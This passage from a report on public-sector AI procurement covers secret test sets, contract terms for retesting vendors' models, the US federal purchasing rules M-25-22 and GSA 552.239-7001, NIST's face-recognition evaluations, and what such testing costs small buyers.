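A losing bidder has to take the agency's word that it followed these steps, and can't tell whether the people behind the test were impartial. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, object to secret tests mainly because the testers may have conflicts of interest or biased graders. Their concern is with companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to some of the developers they rank. Such a company could deliberately favour a client. Even if it acts in good faith, graders who wrote the client's training data may prefer answers written in their own style.

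The researchers simulated the second problem with AI models in place of people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly the same public ranking, each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that same copy only 39.1% of the time. On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead by GPT-4o's judgments and 81 points behind by Claude's.

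The choice of judge mattered, but the experiment cannot show which judge was biased. Claude's copy may have been better, in which case GPT-4o was the biased judge. Human experts might also judge differently. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and methods, and that firms that help train models should not also test them.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. Their best example is the SAT. The College Board keeps the exam's current questions secret but publishes its specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues also rate four AI tests by similar criteria.

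| Test | Secrecy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Low | High | High |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| NIST face recognition | Medium to high | Moderate | High |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they only partly support the proposal. HELM is the most open and is highly trusted, while SEAL is the most secretive and is trusted least. But NIST is more trusted than Chatbot Arena despite having the same ratings for secrecy and openness, probably because it is a government institute with nothing to sell. Publishing a design does not make the tester neutral, and Chatbot Arena's published rules did not stop developers from testing many versions and reporting the best.

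The SAT has years of data on how candidates did afterwards, which new AI tests lack. The agency can start collecting similar data by counting the letters each desk returns as misrouted. If a product scored 90% on the test but the desks return 20% of its letters, the test was unrepresentative or the product has changed.

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding scoring thresholds and the formula that combines scores, because developers can tune to them. This advice suits a public leaderboard better than a purchase. If bidders know that appeals count for more, they may spend their two weeks getting appeals right, which is what the agency wants. The agency should publish its letter types, weights, thresholds and retry rules, and keep only the letters and answers secret.

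A bidder could then object that 60 handwritten appeals are too few, but it could not detect a wrong answer to letter 212. An outside auditor could find such errors by checking 50 random letters under a confidentiality agreement. If 10% of the answers were wrong, the auditor would have a 0.5% chance of finding no errors.

### When the buyer bears the loss

These objections carry less weight against a buyer than against a company that sells rankings. An agency that cheats on its own test gets worse software, and nobody else has to rely on its figures. Stenstrom and colleagues concede that readers cannot verify results from their hidden tasks. That is a serious weakness in a published ranking of eleven systems, but it matters much less to a buyer that can inspect its own files.

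The agency does not bear the whole loss, though. A claimant whose appeal goes to the wrong desk may lose months of income, while the agency may pay only for some extra handling. Supply Ontario approved the scribes, but doctors and patients have to deal with the errors. An official who chose the software may also want it to look like a success. A government agency therefore needs the outside auditor more than a firm that bears all the losses from its own mistakes, although even a buyer with a great deal to lose can write a careless answer key.

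### A product that passes overall but fails on handwritten appeals

An overall score can hide a severe weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 78.7 out of 100 across all the IB² tasks but only 7.3 on the database tasks. Suppose product E gets these results in the agency's test.

| Kind of letter | Share of post | Score | Letters misrouted per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed application | 55% | 95% | 275 |
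| Handwritten application | 25% | 90% | 250 |
| Typed appeal | 10% | 90% | 100 |
| Handwritten appeal | 6% | 60% | 240 |
| Mixed | 4% | 85% | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 90.8% | 925 |

Product E scores well above the overall minimum of 85% but below the 80% minimum for handwritten appeals. Even allowing for the small sample, its true accuracy on handwritten appeals is unlikely to be above 72%.

Before the test, the agency estimated that a misrouted application costs $5 and a misrouted appeal costs $100, including the cost of late hearings. It also estimated that a clerk costs $2 per letter and misroutes 5% of letters of every kind. Clerks could keep sorting the handwritten letters, which the mailroom can pick out at a glance. This table treats mixed letters as typed and leaves out the vendor's fee.

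| Who sorts the letters | Staff time per week | Cost of errors per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks sort everything | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| Product E sorts everything | $0 | $42,625 | $42,625 |
| Clerks sort handwritten letters, product E the rest | $6,200 | $21,000 | $27,200 |

Handwritten appeals are 6% of the post but cause more than half of product E's error costs. If the agency had looked only at the overall score, it would have bought a product that costs more than using none. Even if the true accuracy on handwritten appeals were 72%, letting product E sort all the post would cost $35,425 a week. The agency therefore buys product E for typed letters only, which is fair only if the invitation to bid allowed partial awards.

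### Contract terms that follow from the test

The contract should let the agency retest the product whenever the vendor changes the model, version, host, settings or system prompt. The vendor gives 30 days' notice, and the new version does not sort live letters until it passes. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not be told when that model changes, so the agency also retests every quarter. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* similarly dates every result because hosts can change their software and settings.

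Changes can also improve a product. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes the consultant Will Falk, who objected that Ontario's audit had judged scribes from 2024 and that better ones had since appeared. Falk may be right, but a buyer can find out only by testing the newer versions.

The vendor has to improve how its product sorts handwritten appeals before it can sell the agency the rest of the service. The contract might give the vendor 60 days and two retests, each on 60 fresh letters, with results reported only as "pass" or "fail". The number of retests needs a limit because a poor product can pass by luck. A product that sorts 70% of handwritten appeals correctly has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% on 60 letters, and about a 16% chance of doing so at least once in three tries.

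If an update makes the product worse, the agency needs the right to return to the last version that passed. The vendor should keep that version available for at least 90 days after each change. The vendor can promise this only if it controls the model or has the same promise from the developer. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time, and no reseller could have restored it. The agency should therefore keep enough trained clerks to sort the appeals by hand for a few weeks.

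Payment can follow the same pass rule. At 20 cents a letter, the vendor would earn $1,380 a week for the typed and mixed letters, and another $620 once the product passes on handwritten ones. If the product fails a retest on any kind of letter, payment for that kind stops until it passes again. Tying the fee to each point of accuracy would be a mistake, because an unchanged product can easily score 5 points higher or lower on a different set of 300 letters.

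Vendors may resist terms like these, as they did with a US General Services Administration clause covered in the next section. Their one good reason would be that, once payment depends on the score, the agency saves money when the product fails, and only the agency holds the letters and answers. Bansal and Maini's worry about conflicts of interest then applies to the buyer too. To make the arrangement fair, the contract should let the vendor appeal a failed retest to an independent expert, who can read the letters and rescore the answers without showing them to the vendor.

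## What governments have required and tried

The US government has written several of the contract terms above into the rules for its own purchases. Since 2025 those rules have favoured test data that vendors cannot see. NIST has run hidden tests of face recognition software for much longer and published the results. There is therefore detailed evidence of what hidden tests can find, but little so far on whether the purchasing rules lead agencies to buy better products.

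### The federal rule on test data

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how to buy and use technology. In March 2024 its memorandum M-24-10 advised them to watch for overfitting to known test data. If a vendor might have had access to the data an agency tested with, the agency was supposed to make sure, where practicable, that the vendor had not trained its system on that data. This advice was hard to follow because vendors rarely show customers their training data.

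In September, OMB issued M-24-18, a memorandum specifically about buying AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), as the memorandum is titled, gave agencies until December to bring contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety into line with M-24-10. A January 2025 executive order rescinded both memoranda, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

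The current rule is in OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, usually called M-25-22, issued in April 2025. When agencies independently evaluate an AI system, they "must use data they have defined". That data "should not be accessible to the vendor" and should closely resemble what the system will handle in use. The benefits agency's set of old letters, drawn at random from the mailroom's scans, fits this description.

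The memorandum requires agencies to define the test data but only recommends that they keep it from the vendor, so an agency with a good reason to show a vendor its test items could still comply. It also sets no minimum test size or pass mark. An agency could satisfy it with 20 letters, few enough for a weak product to pass by luck.

OMB also does not explain what "accessible" means for a product that runs on the vendor's servers. If it means the vendor must never receive the items, agencies could test only products they run on their own computers. If it means the vendor must not have the items before the test, a hosted product can qualify, but its vendor may still log them during the test. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB helps limit this risk by telling agencies to ensure that contracts permanently ban the use of their non-public data to train publicly or commercially available AI without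 explicit consent, and that vendors keep data only when they reasonably need it for the contract.

OMB placed the rule on hidden test data among the terms that contracts must contain for continued monitoring, which agencies might do every three or six months. Under a separate instruction, agencies choosing between bidders must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" and should consider building a test environment on their own networks. The rule on hidden data may not apply to this earlier test, when a buyer has most to gain from it. GAO's summary of the memorandum words the instruction more weakly, listing tests before award among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do.

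### The exception for tests run by vendors

OMB also lets agencies have the vendor run the test "when most appropriate". The agency must then monitor the vendor closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures and cannot prohibit the agency from sharing the results internally.

This exception removes most of the benefit of secrecy, because a vendor that runs the test has to hold the items and usually the correct answers. An agency that uses the exception should at least ask for the product's answer to every letter. A claim of 90% accuracy alone would not meet OMB's standard, since nobody could reproduce it. With the product's answers, the agency's experts could regrade a random 50 to see whether the vendor had scored them fairly, though they could not tell whether the vendor had adjusted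 the product to the test letters beforehand.

### Who has to follow it

M-25-22 covers federal agencies other than the intelligence agencies, and it excludes AI that is part of a national security system. A state benefits agency may copy the rule but is not bound by it. The memorandum applies to contracts that result from invitations to bid issued from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency extends after that date.

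It also excludes AI inside a common commercial product, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. An agency decides whether a product qualifies by asking whether it is widely sold to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. Software bought mainly to sort letters with AI would fail the second test, so the rule would apply. But the exclusion covers a growing amount of office software, and an AI summary in an email program can mislead a caseworker just as one from a separate product can.

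M-25-22 was still current policy when GAO published its review in April 2026, and software companies were citing it in comments to the government that summer.

### What 13 federal purchases looked like

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. It chose them for variety, so they do not represent federal purchases in general. The 44 contracts and agreements for these purchases dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22. The review therefore cannot show whether the memorandum worked, but it describes the buying practices the memorandum would have to change.

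Officials at all the agencies GAO spoke to had trouble deciding how to test AI, both before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined universal test exists because AI services are so varied and complex. That is a reason for each agency to build a test from its own work, but doing so requires skilled staff. At Veterans Affairs, officials responsible for a system that helps assess benefits claims said they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Of the 13 purchases, this system is the closest to the benefits agency's letter sorter.

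Two programmes tested products before committing to them. One was Maven, a defence programme that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial images. It gave several vendors fairly small contracts so that it could try their products before making larger purchases. The Defense Department had first funded Maven without clear requirements in order to move quickly, and Maven's officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. So they now write performance requirements for the models into follow-on contracts before signing them.

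The other programme is USAi, a GSA platform that gives federal staff access to chatbots from several developers. GSA regularly repeats a set of tests on the leading models, partly to find out whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. It also runs reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. GAO gives no scores for either programme and does not report whether vendors could see the test items. Both programmes are useful examples of testing before buying, but they provide no evidence about keeping test items secret.

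The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made two purchases with weaker arrangements. One was a system to help draft local plans for reducing disaster damage. FEMA could not meet its deadlines if it negotiated a new contract, so it ordered the system under an existing one. The terms of that contract did not let officials require the vendor to run tests after the award.

The second system assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images. FEMA staff found that it had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of their feedback, and FEMA used the vendor for another 12 months. GAO pointed out that colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not benefit from what these staff had learned. By February 2026 FEMA had stopped using both systems.

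In one case, an evaluation clearly changed a decision. Veterans Affairs had paid for software to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the software in January 2023, before putting it into service, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Officials wrote down no lessons from the case, although the department had several other AI purchases meant to prevent suicide.

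None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons. GAO recommended that they do so and send the lessons to a shared repository that GSA was setting up for federal agencies, and all four agreed. Agencies could safely share test designs and contract wording there, but they should leave out the test items, since each additional reader could leak them.

### GSA's contract clause

M-25-22 gives instructions to agencies, while a clause that GSA drafted in 2026 (552.239-7001) would place duties directly on vendors. Many federal agencies order from contracts that GSA has negotiated, so a standard GSA clause can apply to far more purchases than one written by a single agency's lawyers.

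GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks. The government would test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could not offer a specially tuned version for the test. The vendor would have to supply the tools to run the benchmarks automatically, and the government would not have to disclose its test data or methods.

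The draft also classified the benchmarks and test data as government data. Vendors could not train on such data, had to limit how many of their staff could read it, and had to delete it when the contract ended. With this clause, the benefits agency would no longer depend on each provider's standard terms to protect its letters, though it would still have to trust the vendor to comply.

In June GSA published a revised draft for public comment. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compare the two versions for the law firm Holland & Knight in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The table shows the differences that matter most for testing.

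| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Large language models, with exceptions |
| Disclosure of test data and methods | Never required | Required if the government ends a contract over the results |
| Vendor staff reading government data | Only when strictly necessary, with a log | Blocked by automated controls in normal operation |
| Access to a replacement model for testing | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | A minimum evaluation period, with 30 days' notice |
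| Vendor's liability for removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, no stated limit | Capped at a share of the contract's value |

Under the June draft, vendor staff should not be able to see the letters at all. This rule may protect a test set more than the ban on training does, since a bidder's employees have the most to gain from reading the letters.

The new duty to disclose is fair to a vendor that is about to lose its contract, but the agency has to retire any test items it shows the vendor. It can limit the loss by basing its decision on a separate batch of letters, so that it has to retire only those.

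The clause is narrower than M-25-22, which covers letter sorters built on either large language models or older kinds of classifier. The clause would cover only those built on large language models, even if the older kind made more mistakes.

### What the assessments measure

The assessments in the GSA drafts mainly cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", not how well a product does its job. The March draft adds "other factors determined by the Government", which it does not specify but which could include accuracy on a particular task.

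The emphasis and the penalties both follow a presidential order that requires federal AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the March draft, the government could suspend a system for poor performance until the vendor fixed it, but the vendor would have to pay for the system's removal only if the government ended the contract for a violation of those principles.

A letter-sorting product could pass all the named assessments and still send 40% of handwritten appeals to the wrong desk. GSA's terms would help the agency run the test but would not set a passing score, so the agency would also need to put its own acceptance threshold in the contract.

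The notice periods are more directly useful for measuring performance. Under the June draft, a vendor would have to notify the agency 30 days before replacing a model, and within seven days of finding that a change had made the system perform worse. The agency could use the evaluation period to compare the old and new versions on its private letters. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one fails.

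### Vendors' objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, asked GSA to drop undisclosed government benchmarks. It argued that companies cannot build to specifications they cannot see, and that different agencies' tests would be subjective and inconsistent. It wanted agencies to use public, widely accepted benchmarks instead. Public benchmarks would make the requirements predictable, but they would also bring back contamination and tuning to the test, which undisclosed benchmarks could avoid.

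The alliance also complained that GSA had ignored OMB's direction to let vendors run their own tests where appropriate. M-25-22 permits this under certain conditions but does not direct it.

A more practical complaint was that many software platforms don't let customers run automated tests. If staff can use a product only through a screen, running 300 letters three times would mean entering 900 letters by hand, which would take 15 hours at one minute each. An agency could manage that once a year, but probably not for every update.

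The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized developers, acknowledged that the government has a reason to keep specific tests secret, so that companies do not build models just to pass them, but objected to hiding the method as well. It argued that vendors would raise their prices to cover the risk of failing a test they could not foresee, and that small firms without large legal departments would be least able to bear that risk. It also feared that a new administration or an annoyed official could change the standard without outsiders noticing.

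It asked for a high-level description of the benchmarks, fixed when the parties sign the contract, and a reasonable time to correct any failure. This seems a sensible compromise because it would keep the items hidden while giving vendors some answer to the objection, discussed earlier, that outsiders cannot check a secret test.

In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, focused on what the tests would measure. It called the requirement for a "neutral, nonpartisan" system subjective and untestable. It also argued that no current language model can guarantee truthful answers every time, and that a company building on another firm's model cannot change how that model behaves. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*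 that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections, including to the neutrality principles.

These objections are strongest against a secret test of neutrality, where two reasonable evaluators might disagree about the right answer and the vendor cannot find out which view the test will follow. They are weaker against a secret test of letter sorting, because the agency can publish the rule for which desk gets each kind of letter, so the vendor knows what it has to achieve. The vendor also chose the underlying model and can usually switch models if the first sorts badly.

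### The clause in force

GSA issued the clause in the autumn as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that the clause incorporated some of the public comments. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some of the companies and groups that had commented were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

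In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a post on a personal blog, Zava (2026) says that the issued clause still combines notice of model changes with access to the replacement model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure when they renew a contract, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. A small agency can't assume that either. It can ask for 30 days with the new model before the old one is withdrawn, but a large vendor may refuse.

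The clause has been in effect for less than two months, too short a time to know how often agencies will use their right to test or whether vendors will leave the federal market because of it.

### NIST's hidden tests of face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software for much longer, at intervals since 2000 and continuously since 2017. A developer sends NIST a compiled copy of its software, and NIST uses its own computers to run it on photographs, such as visa portraits and police mugshots, that the developer never receives. NIST limits how often each developer can submit, which slows down any attempt to learn about the images from repeated scores. It publishes the results under the developers' names.

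Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as a match. A lower threshold finds more true matches but produces more false ones. NIST therefore fixes the rate of false matches, for example at one in 100,000, and compares how many true matches each product misses at that rate. This prevents vendors from improving their results by choosing a favorable threshold.

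In NIST's tests, the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a large mugshot database in 2018, down from 4% in 2014. Developers had never had the photographs, so the gain cannot be explained by software memorising them. NIST attributed the gain mainly to the industry's adoption of a new type of neural network. Public rankings may also have pushed vendors to improve, but there is no comparable group of untested products to show how much.

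In 2019 NIST also reported results for 189 face recognition algorithms by demographic group. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the problem was avoidable. A single overall accuracy figure would not have revealed these differences.

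NIST could find this because it had millions of photographs. With 60 items in a category, a buyer can detect a 20-point drop in accuracy, but not the difference between one false match in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A small private test therefore can't replace a large government one for measuring rare errors.

Some governments have made NIST's results a condition of purchase. A 2022 Virginia law lets police use face recognition software only if the software has found at least 98% of true matches on a relevant NIST data set, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The law sets an acceptance threshold on a test that the vendor cannot see, and police departments pay nothing for the test. But each department still has to judge whether any of NIST's photographs are relevant to its own.

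### When laboratory results did not carry over

During the pandemic, NIST's face recognition test set stopped matching the work because travellers began wearing masks. Its earlier scores had been accurate for the photographs it used, but no longer applied to travellers at an airport. In 2020 NIST added digital masks to its photographs and ran 89 algorithms built before masks became common. The best of them had failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces, and now failed on about 5% of masked ones. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%.

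Images from police cameras differ from mugshots. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police used live face recognition from NEC, which had ranked among the best companies in NIST's tests. The system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. The police partly blamed poor-quality photographs on their watchlist.

This result is consistent with NIST's. Very few people in a football crowd are on a watchlist, so even a low rate of false matches can produce more false alerts than true ones, as Epic's sepsis model did in hospitals. The police could not have worked out the number of false alerts from a vendor's rank in a laboratory test, so they needed a trial with their own cameras and watchlist.

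The police forces of London and South Wales later commissioned such a trial from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the 2023 study, about 400 volunteers walked past the cameras among the public during live police operations. The volunteers' photographs were on the watchlist, so the researchers knew whom the system should recognise. At the setting they examined most closely, it recognised 89% of the volunteers who passed. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

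The police can use these figures to estimate what would happen in the street. Suppose 60,000 people pass the cameras and five of them are on the watchlist. The system would raise about ten false alerts and correctly flag four or five people on the watchlist, so about two thirds of its alerts would be wrong. The police can then judge whether they have enough officers to check each alert before stopping anyone.

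The study also found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between demographic groups at that setting, but at lower settings false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. The police could act on this result by keeping the setting high. With only about 400 volunteers, the study could have missed smaller differences between groups.

The British study tested the whole system, including cameras, lighting and watchlist, while NIST tests only the software. A buyer can draw up a shortlist from NIST's ranking, then run its own trial to choose the product and its settings.

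### NIST's newer tests

In July 2026 NIST began to apply its experience more widely by launching the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which some participants provide data and others provide models. It opened with three tasks and results from only one model, and NIST warned against generalising from those results. AITE is a pilot for now, since one model's scores cannot help a buyer choose between products.

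The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and also part of NIST, concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

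The private benchmarks made it harder for developers to prepare for the whole comparison. But CAISI did not set out to compare public and private versions of the same tasks, as the GSM1k study did for school arithmetic, so its results do not show how much secrecy changed the scores. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and none of the benchmarks involved sorting an agency's mail. A federal agency can use CAISI's findings to rule out a model with poor security, but it still has to test the remaining products on its own letters.

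## What it costs and how small buyers can manage

A police department can read NIST's face recognition rankings for free, but no government laboratory keeps a test set of claims letters, so the benefits agency has to pay for its own. Most of the money goes to the people who decide the right answers. The figures in this budget are invented.

| Work | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labelling | 300 letters, two experts, 20 minutes each, $60 an hour | $12,000 |
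| Settling disagreements | 50 hours at $60 | $3,000 |
| Engineering | Connecting the products, writing the scoring program | $8,000 |
| Total | | $23,000 |

A small contract needs about as many test letters as a large one, so the test would cost 46% of a $50,000 contract but less than 0.5% of a $5 million one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) puts the median US state contract for AI at about $1 million, based on more than 600 contracts. The test would cost 2.3% of a contract that size.

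### What can raise or lower the bill

The twenty minutes allowed for each letter includes time to remove personal details and write criteria for the summaries, as well as to choose between two desks. If the agency tests only sorting, and each expert needs five minutes a letter, labelling costs $3,000 and the whole test $14,000. Other buyers need more expensive experts. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* puts a US radiologist's time at about $284 an hour. At that rate, the 250 hours of labelling and settling disagreements would cost $71,000 instead of $15,000.

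A hospital can save some of this time by having radiologists label cases during their ordinary work. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) suggest this in *The Challenge Dataset*, after building a test set of 410 chest X-rays at Trillium Health Partners, a community hospital system in Ontario. They estimated that such a set needs only about 1% of the X-rays the site takes in a year. The set was still large enough to show that four AI models caught fewer abnormal X-rays than their developers had reported, with an average gap of 20.7%. Only one of the four came from an outside company, so the average does not measure how much vendors exaggerate.

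A test can also take much longer to finish than the hours of work it requires. In Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist says that auditing two models required 115 hours of work but took eight to ten months. At $60 an hour, the work would cost only $6,900. But a vendor could replace its model during those months, so the agency should finish labelling before it invites bids.

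The budget leaves out legal work, running the products and yearly renewal. Ten hours of legal advice on records requests and data terms, at $300 an hour, would add $3,000. Running four products three times on 300 letters, at 20 cents a letter, would add $720. Buying hardware to keep the letters in the building could cost far more. *Paying for clinical AI* cites a locally hosted AI system whose servers cost over $200,000. That system was for daily use, but a test needs a machine for only a few days, so a small buyer should rent or borrow one.

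Replacing 100 letters a year would cost the agency $5,000 a year, a third of what it originally spent on labelling and settling disagreements. If retesting after updates costs another $2,000 a year, the test would cost $37,000 over three years, excluding legal work. At 20 cents a letter, the vendor would charge $312,000 over the same period to sort all the agency's post, so testing would add about 12%.

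### When a test pays for itself

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the product the agency would otherwise buy falls short, and an 80% chance that the test reveals the shortfall if there is one. The test then prevents a bad purchase 16% of the time (0.20 × 0.80). It is worth $23,000 only if a bad purchase would cost the agency more than about $144,000 ($23,000/0.16).

The benefits agency could lose that much within months. By its own estimates, letting product E sort all the post would cost $10,625 a week more than using clerks, even before the vendor's fee, so the extra cost would pass $144,000 in 14 weeks. By contrast, a firm that pays $50,000 for a tool to draft internal memos would soon notice bad drafts and stop using it. It could lose little more than the contract price, so a $23,000 test would not be worth the money.

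The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of this table changes the original case only as described.

| Change | Cost of test | Avoided loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23,000 | $144,000 |
| 5% chance that the product falls short | $23,000 | $575,000 |
| 50% chance that the product falls short | $23,000 | $57,500 |
| 50% chance that the test reveals it | $23,000 | $230,000 |
| Five minutes a letter | $14,000 | $87,500 |
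| Experts at $284 an hour | $79,000 | $494,000 |

The chance that a product falls short makes a big difference, and buyers know little about it. The agency could start from its own record. If two of its last ten software purchases were disappointing, 20% is a reasonable guess.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of finding the better of two acceptable products. Suppose the test has a one in four chance of leading the agency to a product that misroutes 20 fewer appeals a week. At $100 per appeal, the expected saving is $26,000 a year, which alone would cover the test. The calculation also leaves out the cost of rejecting a good product by mistake, which matters more for small tests. If the agency counts only its own losses, and not the income claimants lose when appeals are misrouted, it will test too little.

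### What a test of 50 letters can do

Labelling 50 randomly drawn letters costs $2,000, and settling disagreements costs $500. Suppose setting up and running the test costs another $2,500, since a clerk could put the letters through each product's ordinary screen and record the answers in a spreadsheet. The total is then $5,000.

If this smaller test has a 60% chance of revealing a bad product, it is worth its cost when the avoided loss exceeds about $42,000. The full test costs $18,000 more and raises that chance by 20 percentage points, so it prevents a bad purchase another 4% of the time. That is worth the extra money only if the loss would exceed $450,000. On these assumptions, the small test is the better choice for losses between about $42,000 and $450,000.

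How much the smaller test misses depends on how bad the product is. This table shows how often products would reach an 85% threshold on a simple random sample.

| True accuracy | Passes with 50 letters | Passes with 300 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | Almost never |
| 78% | 11% | Under 1% |
| 82% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% | 88% | Over 99% |

With a test of fifty letters, the agency will nearly always catch a very poor product, but it will also reject a good one about 12% of the time. It can reduce this risk by rejecting a product immediately only if the product gets 35 or fewer right, and by labelling more letters if the score is close to the threshold. A product with a true accuracy of 85% would score 35 or lower less than 1% of the time.

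The small test is also much worse at finding a weakness in one kind of letter. Fifty random letters would include about three handwritten appeals. Product E, which sends 40% of those to the wrong desk, would pass about nine times in ten. A buyer limited to 50 letters should choose them according to the mistake it fears most. If 25 of them were handwritten appeals and a product had to send at least 20 of those to the right desk, product E would fail 97% of the time. The agency would have only 25 letters for everything else, so its estimate of overall accuracy would be very rough.

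The agency also can't reliably tell similar products apart with 50 letters. Their scores would have to differ by about 15 points, compared with 7 points with 300 letters.

### City governments

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. The cities had no standard test data for public-sector work. Vendors reported results on their own data, so employees could not compare products. Some vendors refused to give any figures. One privacy specialist asked vendors for performance figures but did not know what counted as a good one.

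Four of the 19 employees had evaluated purchased products themselves, and all four worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents. One of these cities had to devise its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to get them. Seven employees thought monitoring and auditing were the vendor's job. Only three of the 19 worked in cities with fewer than 200,000 residents, so the study provides little evidence about the smallest buyers, which probably test less.

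Purchasing rules can also get in the way of testing. The cities had to sign a contract before they could use a product behind a paywall. Staff could often buy cheap tools on a government payment card without a competitive tender, and in some cities without any review. A $23,000 test is hardest to justify for these tools, so they may get no check at all. An employee with a payment card could at least test a tool on 50 letters during the first month of a subscription, if someone has removed the personal data and the terms ban the vendor from training on the letters.

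### Hospitals

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey of US hospitals, about half of which responded. In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had checked the accuracy of at least some models on their own or their health system's data, and 71% had checked most or all of them.

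By what appears to be the stricter measure, 41% of independent hospitals had checked accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. That gap had grown from 22 points to 35 in a year. Among "critical access" hospitals, which are very small and remote, 59% had checked accuracy, compared with 74% of other hospitals. The survey counted tests on the health system's data, so some member hospitals may have relied on a test run centrally. The gap between independent and system hospitals may therefore partly reflect the advantage of sharing tests, though systems also tend to have more money and staff.

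Small hospitals may lack cases as well as staff. According to the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), many rural hospitals do not have the patient volume, expertise or resources to adapt or maintain AI models. If sepsis were as common as in the Michigan study, a hospital with 1,000 patients a year would need more than two years to collect 100 cases.

A buyer's claim to have tested a product can mean very little. In a survey that UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh hospital system, ran with KLAS Research, 92% of health systems said they evaluated outside AI products before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated place to do it. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that just 25 executives took part, and that some organisations ran formal test cases with vendors while others held limited pilots.

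As head of the US Food and Drug Administration, Robert Califf said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Mass General Brigham's silent trial of Epic's sepsis model suggests he was too pessimistic about the largest systems. His doubt is more plausible for a hospital with a few dozen beds and no data scientist.

### Governments in poorer countries

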